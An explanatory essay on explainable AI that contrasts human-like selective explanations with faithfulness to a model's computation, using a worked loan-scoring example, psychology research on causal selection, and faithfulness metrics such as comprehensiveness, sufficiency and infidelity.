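# Human-like selective explanations and faithfulness to what the model computed

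## What AI explanations are, and why the everyday kind raises a worry

An AI explanation is an account, for a human reader, of why an AI system produced a particular output, such as why it refused a loan or labelled a scan as suspicious. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to supply such accounts. Miller's review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, first posted in 2017 and published in a journal in 2019, treats an explanation as the answer to a why-question. It distinguishes this from a justification, which argues that a decision is a good one and need not describe how the system reached it. The two are easy to confuse because the same sentence can often serve as either.

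Part of the demand for explanations is legal. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that people in this position must be able to understand which of their personal data were used in the decision and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The court held that sending the customer the algorithm would not be enough, because an algorithm alone is not a concise and intelligible explanation.

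### A calculation too long to read

The court's point about algorithms follows from how a machine-learning model works. The model turns its inputs (an income, a word, a patch of an image) into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many intermediate steps, and returns a score or a piece of text. A computer sets the multipliers, called parameters, during training by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are good enough. Programmers don't choose the individual values, so they have no reasons for them that someone could look up.

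Anyone with a copy of an AI model can inspect every number in it, but the numbers do not give a reason that a person can follow. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes the inside of a modern model as potentially millions of interdependent variables. That was before large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, which can have hundreds of billions of parameters (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026, *From Plausible to Actionable*). Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer a model's internal steps, but their results are hard to use without advanced expertise. Even developers often find it difficult to predict how and why general-purpose models will behave in certain ways, according to the International AI Safety Report of 2026, as quoted by Computer Weekly.

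The problem does not arise for a simple model. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, whereas a complex model needs a simpler stand-in. A very small example is therefore helpful, because a reader can see the whole calculation and check any proposed explanation against it.

Imagine a lender whose model gives a typical applicant a score of 3 and then adds or subtracts points for whatever is untypical about the person applying. A score below 0 means refusal. One applicant has a low income (−1), a recent missed payment (−2), a postcode that the model counts heavily against her (−4) and a long spell with the same employer (+1). Her score is

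3 − 1 − 2 − 4 + 1 = −3,

and the model refuses the loan.

### Feature attribution

Feature attribution gives each input, or "feature", a number for its share in the output. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, produce post-hoc explanations, which come from a separate program that runs after the decision and plays no part in it.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME makes many altered copies of a case by deleting some of its parts, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum of a limited number of inputs to the results, giving the copies closest to the original the most influence. The weights are the explanation. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME returns a short list in which sneezing and headache count towards the prediction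 and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Ribeiro and his co-authors wrote that often an explanation can be completely faithful only if it is a complete description of the model, so LIME aims to match the model's behaviour only near the case being explained.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is Lundberg and Lee's method. They showed that LIME and five other existing methods all approximate a model with a formula of the same shape:

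g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₘzₘ

Here φ₀ is a base value, each z is 1 if the input is present and 0 if it is missing, and each other φ is the credit that input receives. SHAP's base value is the model's expected output when none of the inputs are known. SHAP then reveals the inputs one at a time and records how much each changes the expected output. The change can depend on which inputs were revealed earlier, so SHAP averages over every possible order (in practice, over a sample of them). Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of credits meets three conditions they considered desirable, including that the credits and the base value add up exactly to the model's output.

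The loan model already has this shape. Each input moves the score by the same amount regardless of the order in which the inputs are revealed. If the average score is 3 and the inputs are statistically independent, the SHAP explanation of the refusal is the list −1, −2, −4, +1.

Such a list does not establish which inputs the decision depended on. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) give a small example in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*. A system has three inputs, A₁, A₂ and A₃, each either present (1) or absent (0). It computes the score A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃ and outputs yes if the score is at least 1. With all three present, the score is 22, and SHAP credits A₁ and A₂ with 6 points each and A₃ with 10. A₃ is therefore the most "important" input, but if it is removed, the score is 2 and the answer is still yes. A₃ never changes the answer, whatever the other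 two inputs are, because it only raises scores that are already at least 1.

### Counterfactual explanation and the decisive factor

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different output. The standard example, from Wachter and colleagues, is a person refused a loan on an income of £30,000 who learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. Someone can produce such an explanation by changing the input and running the model again, without examining the model's internals. Wachter and colleagues prefer counterfactuals that change as little as possible, though they add that a few different ones may be more helpful than the single smallest change. The Court of Justice similarly suggested telling people how far a variation in their data would have altered the result.

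Fernández-Loría and colleagues make the idea exact. Take a set of inputs and replace each of them with some neutral value, such as the average. The set explains the decision if two things hold:

- replacing the whole set changes the decision;
- replacing only some of its members does not.

The second condition excludes inputs that could stay as they are without affecting the outcome. A decision may have several explanations in this sense. The paper lists three for one refusal of credit, each sufficient by itself: the size of the loan, the applicant's income, and a pair of credit scores.

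The simplest case is a decisive factor, an input or step whose change alone would have changed the output. This idea rests on a view Miller traces to David Hume, that one event caused another if the second would not have occurred without the first. In the loan model, the test replaces one input at a time with the typical applicant's value, so that input's contribution drops to 0.

| Input | Contribution | Score without it | Decision without it |
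|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | −1 | −2 | Refuse |
| Recent missed payment | −2 | −1 | Refuse |
| Postcode | −4 | +1 | Approve |
| Long employment | +1 | −4 | Refuse |

Postcode is the only decisive input. The missed payment changed the score by two points, but without it the score would have been −1 and the lender would still have refused.

Neither low income nor the missed payment is decisive alone, but replacing both with typical values brings the score to exactly 0, which is not below the threshold, so together they form a second counterfactual explanation. Whether a factor is decisive also depends on the value that replaces it. A typical income would not have changed this applicant's refusal, but an income high enough to earn +2 points would have, and a lender could truthfully tell her so. "Decisive" here always means decisive in comparison with the typical applicant. The term also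 describes only the model, so the fact that the postcode decided the refusal is not evidence that people who live there repay their loans less reliably.

### Self-explanation and chain of thought

A more obvious way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask for one. A self-explanation is a language model's account, in ordinary language, of why it gave its answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues find self-explanations appealing because they are accessible. The user needs no training in statistics, and the vocabulary can suit the reader. They also stress that the model produces the explanation by the same process as any other output. If a lender used a language model to assess loans and asked for its reasons, it might reply that a recent missed payment suggests trouble managing debt. That may have been the basis for the model's assessment, but nothing in the procedure guarantees it,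 and experiments are needed to find out how often such replies are accurate. Some of the evidence is encouraging. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), self-explanations helped other models predict the behaviour of every model in the study.

A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models a few worked examples in which the solution came before the result. In one example, a man has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The solution states that 2 cans make 6 balls and adds 5 and 6 before giving the answer, 11. Large models that saw such examples wrote out their own steps on new problems and got many more of them right. When the models wrote the reasoning after the answer instead, their accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems was about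 the same as with no reasoning. So a chain of thought can help a model reach its answer, which an explanation written afterwards cannot do.

This makes it tempting to read the chain as a transcript of the model's reasoning. Wei and his colleagues called it an "interpretable window" on the model's behaviour, but noted that how to fully account for the computations behind an answer remained an open question. Later authors have not always kept this caveat. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought and estimated that 244 of them also presented the technique as a way of interpreting the model. The share was higher among the papers on medical AI, at 16 of 42. The prose of a chain of thought also encourages this reading. As Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) observes, it sounds like a tutor helping a student,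 and it can sound that way whether or not it reflects what the model is doing.

Even a good chain of thought must leave something out. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe turning a computation spread across a whole network into a single line of prose as lossy compression, and they warn against treating every omission as a falsehood. Their caution seems right for explanations generally. Any explanation short enough to read will leave out most of what happened, and it is hard to know whether the omissions mattered.

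### Explaining as people do

In the years when LIME and SHAP appeared, most researchers in the field relied on their own sense of what a good explanation looks like. In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) reviewed the reading list of a workshop on explainable AI. Of the 17 listed papers that were on the subject, 11 cited no social-science research on explanation, and only one based its method on any. Miller et al. acknowledged that the sample was small but considered it representative of the papers they knew.

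Miller's longer review was meant to fill the gap. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and urged the field to start from how people explain things to one another, including their habit of picking one or two causes out of many. He argued that a layperson cannot be expected to understand a complete chain of causes, however well it is presented, so a system that prints one out has not yet explained anything. He also allowed that explanations can have purposes other than passing on knowledge, and that when the aim is to win a user's trust, it may sometimes be better to offer a less likely explanation that the user finds more convincing.

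That last possibility worried others. In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, also from 2017, Herman wrote of a "direct conflict" between explanations that best describe a model and explanations tailored to their recipient.

The loan model illustrates the worry. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that it refused her because of her recent missed payment. She will probably accept this, since it is a familiar kind of reason and the missed payment did lower her score by two points. But she would have been refused even with a clean payment record, and the lender hasn't told her that she would have got the loan if not for her postcode.

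## How people select explanations

When people explain an event, they leave out most of the causes they know about. For an experiment published in 1982, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote a short story about a Mr Jones, who drives through a yellow light and dies when a truck driven by a teenager on drugs hits his car. Miller reports that another psychologist, Denis Hilton, later mapped the story's causal chain. The story is only a few paragraphs long, but the chain had over 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant to the crash. Someone explaining the accident would mention very few of them because, according to Hilton, a full chain is often too large for anyone to take in.

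Selection is one of four findings from Miller's survey that he believed most AI researchers did not know about. Another is that people ask why-questions with an alternative in mind. They want to know why P happened rather than Q, which Miller calls the foil. He also found that causes explain better than probabilities do. A student who asks why she got 50% on an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most of the class got about 50%. Finally, explanations are social. They are part of a conversation, and the explainer fits them to what the listener already seems to believe.

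According to Miller, the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that people's choice among causes was essentially arbitrary. Later research has mostly contradicted this view, and several criteria for choosing causes recur in that research.

### Difference from the foil

A fire needs both a spark and oxygen, but people normally explain it by the spark alone. The philosopher Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, argues that the features of the causes cannot fully account for such choices, because the same cause may explain an event for one person and not for another. During a famine in India, a farmer may blame the drought, while a World Health Organization official blames the government for not storing enough food. Lipton thinks they are answering different questions, because the farmer is comparing this year with other years and the official is comparing India with other countries.

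Under Lipton's Difference Condition, explaining why P happened rather than Q requires citing a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Suppose Smith had untreated syphilis and then developed paresis, a brain disease that syphilis can cause. If Jones never had syphilis, Smith's syphilis explains why he developed paresis and Jones did not. If Jones had syphilis too, Smith's syphilis doesn't explain the difference, even though it still caused his paresis.

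The philosopher David Lewis had proposed an easier test: to explain why P happened rather than Q, cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q. Lewis wrote that he went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash invited him. Lipton argues that if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, since it could not have caused a visit to Oxford, but it would no longer explain his choice.

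The loan model from the previous section shows how much an explanation depends on the foil. Suppose the applicant has a neighbour with the same postcode (−4) and the same long employment (+1), but with a typical income and no missed payments. The neighbour scores 3 − 4 + 1 = 0 and gets the loan. If the applicant asks why the lender refused her and not her neighbour, the Difference Condition rules out the postcode, because they share it. But when she is compared with the typical applicant, the postcode is the only decisive factor.

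The condition allows the lender to cite the missed payment, even though a clean record alone would not have got her the loan. Lipton acknowledged that there will seldom be only one causal difference between the two cases, and he left open what an explanation should cite when there are several.

### Abnormality

Faulty seals explain the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger better than oxygen in the atmosphere does, even though oxygen was a known cause and the seals were only a likely one. Hilton and Ben Slugoski accounted for this in the same year with their abnormal conditions model, in which explainers use the background knowledge they share with their hearers to pick out whatever was unusual. Faulty seals are unusual in a shuttle, while oxygen is present at every launch.

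Kahneman and Tversky had already found something similar using a story about Mr Jones. In one version he takes an unusual route home to enjoy the view, and in another he takes his normal route but leaves early. They asked readers to imagine being in his family and complete a sentence beginning "if only". Readers of the first version tended to change the route, and readers of the second tended to change the departure time. Neither group simply picked the least probable event in the story. Readers who took the side of the truck driver's family more often changed something the teenage driver had done.

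"Abnormal" can mean rare, but it can also mean against the rules. In *What Explains Causal Selection?*, Woodward describes an experiment in which a department allows its staff, but not its professors, to take pens from the secretary's desk. A staff member and a professor each take one, leaving the secretary without a pen to write down an important message. People rate the professor's action more highly as a cause than the staff member's.

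This preference holds when the outcome needed both causes. If either would have been enough by itself, people favour the more normal one. Woodward also avoids the oxygen example, citing experimental evidence that people do not regard a factor as a cause at all if it is always present. He instead contrasts lightning with dry leaves, which are common but not always present.

### Intention, necessity and robustness

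People prefer causes that somebody intended. In experiments by Hilton and colleagues, which Miller summarises, participants rated explanations of a car accident caused by ice on the road. Depending on the version, the ice formed because someone had sprayed the road deliberately, because someone had spilt water by mistake, or because there had been a storm. Participants rated the deliberate act as the best explanation and the storm as the worst. An intention can also displace a more recent cause. If a man dies from poison in his food, the poison explains his death until people learn that someone put it there to murder him.

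People also tend to select events that someone could control. Vittorio Girotto and colleagues wrote a story about a Mr Bianchi, who gets home late and finds his wife unconscious. She later dies. A stop at a bar had delayed him, as had three events outside his control, such as abnormal traffic. When the researchers asked readers which event they would undo, most chose the stop at the bar, wherever it came in the sequence.

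People value explanations that cite necessary causes. Miller gives the example of beetles that grow long wings only at certain temperatures, and only if they have either of two mutations. The temperature is necessary but neither mutation is, so it better explains why one beetle's wings grew and another's did not, even if we know which mutation the beetle had. People also value sufficiency. If a third mutation produced long wings at any temperature, it would be a better explanation than the temperature and one of the other mutations together.

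Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern devised a measure that gives partial credit for necessity. A cause's responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. In the loan model, the refusal already depends on the postcode, so N is 0 and the postcode's responsibility is 1. The refusal would depend on the missed payment only if the applicant's income were typical. That is one change, so N is 1 and the missed payment's responsibility is 1/2, as is that of her low income. In an experimental game in which teams counted triangles, the measure was better than a simple counterfactual test at predicting how players divided responsibility for the result.

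A robust cause would have produced its effect even if other conditions had been somewhat different. Oxygen is not a very robust cause of fire, since it is often present without one. Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, note that many researchers think the purpose of causal selection is to find robust causes, because these help people predict future cases and intervene in them.

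### Simplicity, generality and coherence

People also judge the explanations that others give them. Miller draws the main criteria from Paul Thagard's theory of explanatory coherence, which holds that people accept an explanation more readily if it fits what they already believe. Other things being equal, an explanation is also better if it cites fewer causes (simplicity) or accounts for more events (generality).

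Stephen Read and Amy Marcus-Newhall tested the last two in 1993 with a story about Cheryl, who has gained weight and suffers from fatigue and nausea. She might have stopped exercising, caught mononucleosis and picked up a stomach virus, each of which would explain one symptom. Participants preferred the explanation that she was pregnant, which would account for all three.

Participants may have preferred pregnancy as the explanation because they thought it more probable. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, points out that three conditions together are usually less likely than one. Read and Marcus-Newhall had asked participants how likely each condition was, and by those ratings the three together were less probable than pregnancy in every story.

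Lombrozo therefore invented diseases whose frequency she could control. Participants had to explain an alien's two symptoms, either by one disease that causes both or by two diseases that cause one each. When she gave no information about how common the diseases were, 96% of participants found the single disease the most satisfying explanation. In one version of a second experiment, she told participants that 50 of the planet's 750 aliens had the single disease, while 610 and 620 had the other two. If the diseases are independent, about 610 × 620 / 750 = 504 aliens have both of the other two, which makes the two-disease explanation about ten times as likely. Over a third of the participants who saw these figures still chose the single disease. Across all the versions, people behaved as if the simpler explanation had started out about four times as likely as the other.

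The preference also affected what people remembered. In a third experiment, participants watched individual aliens being tested and later estimated how common each disease was. When the two-disease explanation was twice as likely, those who had nevertheless chosen the single disease estimated its frequency at 19% on average, while the others estimated 8%, close to the true figure of about 7%.

In her last experiment, Lombrozo told participants how many aliens had each pair of diseases, and the two-disease explanation was one and a half times as likely as the simpler one. Only 17% chose the simpler explanation, compared with 61% of participants who had to work out the odds themselves. This weakens the case that people prefer simplicity regardless of probability. They seem to use simplicity as a substitute for probability when the probability is hard to calculate.

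People do not always prefer explanations with fewer causes. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, compared three causal structures. The preference for simplicity was strong when the causes had to account for two independent effects, as in Lombrozo's experiments, but it was modest in the second structure and reversed in the third. An older study that Miller cites found that people thought "Fred was hungry and had money in his pocket" was a more likely explanation of his going to a restaurant than either half alone, even though two things cannot be more likely together than either is alone.

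### Soundness and completeness

Most of this research asked people which explanations they gave or preferred. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) also measured what people learned about an AI system from its explanations. They distinguished an explanation's soundness (how truthfully each part describes the system) from its completeness (how much of the system it describes). A lender who mentioned only the missed payment would give a sound but very incomplete explanation.

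Their system recommended songs to 17 participants, none with a background in computer science. Each participant named five artists they wanted to hear. The system compared their tastes with those of about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm and chose up to eight songs, using 100 sets of branching rules about features such as loudness and tempo. After each song, a researcher asked the participant why the system had recommended it. The researchers scored each participant's understanding from 0 to 10 by counting correct and incorrect statements.

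The four groups received different explanations on paper. To reduce completeness, the researchers left out material such as the overview of how the program worked. To reduce soundness, they described a simpler stand-in for the program, which in the least sound version used a single feature. (Miller's summary says that the recommendations themselves became less accurate, but the researchers simplified only the explanations.)

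In a study by Kulesza and his co-authors, three of the four highest scores came from the group whose explanations were both highly sound and highly complete. The researchers had expected explanations that full to overload people and a middling version to work best, but most of the middle group scored near the bottom. The group with complete but unsound explanations came second on average. This group was the most positive about the benefits of the explanations relative to the effort, but it included the three people who trusted the explanations least. One of them could not see why the program kept going back to loudness. People given sound but incomplete explanations had some of the worst understanding in the study.

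The researchers concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness, but with only four or five people in each group, the evidence is suggestive at best. Every participant assumed at some point that the program used information it did not have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, although all of them had a full list of its inputs. They were also poor at telling what was wrong with an explanation. The group given unsound explanations and the group given incomplete ones both rated theirs as slightly more sound than complete.

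*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, a user study, qualifies the case for complete explanations. Participants felt more comfortable with summaries, and seeing all the detail at once did not consistently help them criticise the system. When the detail arrived in stages, they took in significantly more of it and reported about as much mental effort as people who saw only a summary.

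### Causal influence and the hearer's expectations

Among the criteria above, necessity and robustness clearly track how much a cause contributed to the outcome. According to Quillien and Lucas, rarity does too. In their theory, people imagine other ways events could have gone and pick the cause that correlates most strongly with the outcome across those possibilities.

Quillien and Lucas illustrate their theory with a game in which a player draws one ball from each of two boxes. One ball in ten is green in the first box, and four in ten are blue in the second. The player wins only by drawing both a green ball and a blue one. Across all possible rounds, weighted by probability, winning has a correlation of 0.61 with drawing green and 0.25 with drawing blue, so under their theory the rarer event is the better explanation of a win. If either ball were enough to win, the correlations would be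 0.36 for green and 0.88 for blue, and the more common event would be the better explanation. This matches the reversal that Woodward describes. Quillien and Lucas add that people mostly imagine possibilities close to what happened, which changes these figures but not their order. In four new experiments, their theory fitted people's judgments better than its rivals did.

Other criteria depend on the hearer. According to Hilton, nobody mentions the oxygen in the Challenger example because everyone already knows about it. He took this from the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation, which include being relevant and saying no more than necessary. The hearer's interests also matter. Miller quotes the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson on a road death that a doctor would attribute to haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence and a town planner to tall shrubs at the turning.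 Hanson considered none of these explanations truer than the others. Coherence with prior belief depends most on the hearer, since a true explanation can fail this test merely because it conflicts with the hearer's mistaken beliefs.

People mix several criteria when they select explanations. The professor's pen made as much difference as the staff member's, so the preference for blaming the professor reflects what people expect of one another. Woodward suggests that this preference may still be useful, because the causes people select are often the best ones to change. He concedes that people sometimes select causes they should not, given their goals.

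Simplicity is reasonable evidence for someone inferring an unknown cause, such as a doctor with a patient, but not for someone explaining a calculation that has already taken place. The loan model gave the postcode heavy weight whether or not that is a simple explanation. Miller noted that a system explaining its own decision does not need to infer the causes, because it is certain of them. That is true of a program that can read its own calculations, but it is a large assumption for a language model.

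In the applicant's case, the criteria lead to different explanations. The postcode has the highest responsibility score. But a missed payment breaks a rule, is at least partly within her control and fits what most people believe about lending, so a person giving an everyday explanation of the refusal might well choose it.

Miller's advice for such conflicts depends on the purpose of the explanation. If the aim is to give the most likely causes, he would use simplicity, generality and coherence to choose among them. If the aim is for people to trust the system, he says these three should rank "beside or even above likelihood".

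Miller holds that truth is necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient. He also endorses Grice's rules, which forbid people to say what they believe to be false. However, in a footnote to his review, he defines the truth condition as covering facts that are "either true or considered likely by the explainee" (the hearer). Read literally, this would allow a false explanation that the hearer finds likely.

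## What faithfulness means and how it is measured

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the model's output. An explanation can have either quality without the other. The paper concerns software that processes language (NLP), but the definitions apply equally well to other models.

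Faithfulness is hard to test because a neural network produces no readable record of its reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg add that nobody had settled what a model's reasoning process is, or how to tell whether two reasoning processes are the same. Researchers had instead tested for properties they thought a good explanation should have, often with a new test for each paper. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind these tests without endorsing them, and each assumption fails in some cases.

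### Three assumptions behind the tests

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it explains two models differently when their predictions are identical. The assumption also justifies checking whether an explanation gives the same predictions as the model. This check is possible when the explanation can be used to make predictions, as LIME's weighted sum can.

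Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found an apparent counterexample in networks that do clock arithmetic, where 10 + 3 = 1. Some networks use a procedure the researchers named Clock, which places the numbers around a circle and adds the two angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. They add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. Other networks use a procedure named Pizza, which finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions and works out which slice of the circle it falls in. This works because pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line through the centre.

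The two procedures produce different patterns of output scores. If the two numbers are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is near the centre, where all the slices meet, and a Pizza network gives the right answer a lower score. A Clock network's scores do not depend on the distance between the numbers in this way. In one network that Zhong and colleagues examined, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the output scores and the Clock formula for about 75%.

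McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, dispute how much the two procedures differ. They argue that both carry out one abstract algorithm, in which each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates and the right answer is the one the sets share. They compare this to a standard search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures. Whether the model assumption fails here therefore depends on how much detail counts as part of the reasoning, which a test that relies on the assumption has to settle first.

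The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Researchers have used it to discredit explanation methods. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes one such attempt, in which researchers changed fewer than 10% of the words in a text on average. The model's output stayed the same, but the explanation's ranking of words by importance changed considerably. The researchers concluded that LIME and another explanation method were fragile. Ju and colleagues reply that the model's reasoning may have changed. An unchanged output is weak evidence that the reasoning stayed the same, since a model choosing at random between two outputs would repeat its answer half the time.

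A simple rule shows the same thing. A second lender's program might refuse anyone who has recently missed a payment or owes more than £10,000. One applicant recently missed a payment and owes £9,900, while another has a clean record and owes £10,100. The two are similar and the program refuses both, but faithful explanations must give different reasons.

The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. It underlies any test in which removing the "important" inputs should change the decision. The second lender's rule also violates this assumption, because the missed payment decides the outcome for an applicant with low debts but makes no difference for one with high debts.

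### Why faithfulness comes in degrees

Jacovi and Goldberg observed that researchers mostly used these assumptions to show that one method after another was not faithful. They considered this unproductive because the result was never in doubt. An explanation approximates the model and loses information, so it will differ from the model on some inputs, and anyone who looks for such an input can expect to find one. They called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". The argument applies to the short explanations that people prefer, but not to an explanation that leaves nothing out, such as the full list of points in the first lender's model.

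They proposed asking instead whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful, and suggested two ways to grade faithfulness. A method might be faithful enough for some models and tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, but not for others, such as answering questions. Or it might be faithful enough for some inputs, and a user could rely on it only for those. They left it to other researchers to define these degrees formally.

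### Three formulas

Two of the most common scales come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that supported each answer. Both scales apply to explanations that pick out part of the input:

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

Here x is the input, r is the part that the explanation picks out, and x∖r is the input without that part. The model is m, j is the output it originally chose, and m(x)ⱼ is the probability it gives j when it receives x. Comprehensiveness is how far that probability falls when the model receives x∖r instead, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is how far it falls when the model receives only r, so a low value is good, despite the name.

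DeYoung and colleagues tested LIME on film reviews by removing the words it ranked highest, in amounts ranging from 1% to 50% of the text. The model's probability for its original prediction fell by an average of 0.187, compared with 0.058 when they removed random words. When they kept only the selected words, the probability fell by an average of 0.093 with LIME's words and 0.330 with random words.

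Explanations that give each input a number need a different scale. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed infidelity:

infidelity = E[(I₁φ₁ + I₂φ₂ + … + Iₙφₙ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

The input x is a list of n numbers, f(x) is the model's score for it, and φ₁ to φₙ are the credits that the explanation gives to those numbers. I is a list of amounts to subtract from the inputs, drawn at random from a distribution the evaluator chooses. Multiplying each amount by its input's credit and adding up the results gives the change in score that the explanation implies, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual change. Infidelity is the squared difference between the two, averaged over many draws of I, which is what E denotes. A perfect explanation has an infidelity of 0.

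We can apply all three scales to the first lender, whose model refused an applicant with a score of −3. We count a refusal as probability 1 and an approval as 0, and we "delete" an input by giving it the typical applicant's value. For infidelity, we use the score itself and delete one input at a time, each equally often.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (1 is best) | Sufficiency (0 is best) | Infidelity (0 is best) |
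|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment only (−2) | 0 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Postcode only (−4) | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| All four inputs | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Citing the missed payment scores badly on every measure, because the missed payment was not decisive and would not have led to the rejection of an otherwise typical application. Citing the postcode does as well as giving the full list on the first two measures, and only the infidelity score reflects what it leaves out.

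These results depend on using the typical applicant as the replacement. Ju and colleagues showed how much such choices matter by comparing three attribution methods on a model that judged whether sentences were positive or negative. When the test deleted the words each method ranked highest, the method that itself works by deleting words scored best (0.541, against 0.477 and 0.466). When the test replaced those words with likely alternatives, the method that works by replacement scored best. The third method did not come first in either test, so Ju and colleagues designed another test that resembled how it works, blanking out words ranked as unimportant, and the third method scored best on that one.

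Infidelity has the same weakness, though Yeh and colleagues present it as a strength. They proved that different choices of I make different existing methods optimal, including the Shapley values behind SHAP. Removal can also produce inputs unlike any in the model's training data. Sun (2026) warns in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that such tests may change the kind of input the model receives or remove useful context. The model's confidence may then fall because the sentence is mangled.

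### When the measures disagree

The first lender's case was easy because one input decided it. Suppose an applicant to the second lender has both a missed payment and debts above £10,000, and the lender tells her only about the missed payment. A missed payment alone leads to refusal, so the explanation's sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0, a perfect score. Its comprehensiveness is also 1 − 1 = 0, the same score an irrelevant input would get, because without the missed payment the program would still have refused her over her debts.

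If the program refused only people with both problems, the results would be reversed. Removing the missed payment would get her the loan, so comprehensiveness would be 1. But the missed payment alone would not lead to refusal, so sufficiency would also be 1, the worst score. Naming both problems passes both tests under either rule. An explanation that selects a single cause can pass both only if that cause was enough by itself and the outcome would not have happened without it. The first lender's postcode met both conditions, but many decisions have no such cause.

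Under the second lender's actual rule, the explanation that scores best on infidelity depends on how the evaluator removes inputs. If the evaluator removes one input at a time, neither removal changes the decision, so the best explanation gives both problems a credit of 0. If the evaluator always removes both together, any two credits that add up to 1 score perfectly, even if all the credit goes to the missed payment.

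In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) called two measures "rank-non-equivalent" if, for some model and input, they rank two explanations in opposite orders. They proved that every pair among sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity is rank-non-equivalent, using a single model with four inputs. The model's score is 20 when all four inputs are present, and removing them one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the explanation is the two inputs with the most credit.

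| Credits for the four inputs | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation ranks first on one measure. The first explanation gives the exact effect of removing each input on its own, but it ranks last on the other two measures because the inputs work in combination. Removing the first input while the others are present lowers the model's score by 12 points, yet the first two inputs alone produce a score of only 1. The measures disagree even though adding an input never lowers the model's score.

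Shanklin and colleagues describe any such measure as three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original (the comparisons), what response from the model would count in the explanation's favour (the assessment), and how to combine the results into one number (the aggregation). Comprehensiveness removes the part of the input that the explanation selects and counts a fall in the model's score as favourable. Sufficiency keeps only that part and counts a fall as unfavourable. Infidelity makes many random comparisons, assesses each by the squared gap between the change the explanation implies and the actual change, and takes the mean. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations.

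Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the measures share one idea of faithfulness, accuracy about the model's behaviour, but that this idea is incomplete. If a lender explains a refusal with "You missed a payment", this could mean that the refusal depended on the missed payment, or that the missed payment was enough for a refusal. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and the words alone do not settle which claim is meant. Shanklin and colleagues think the purpose of the explanation should settle it, and they try this approach on the notices that US lenders must send to applicants they refuse.

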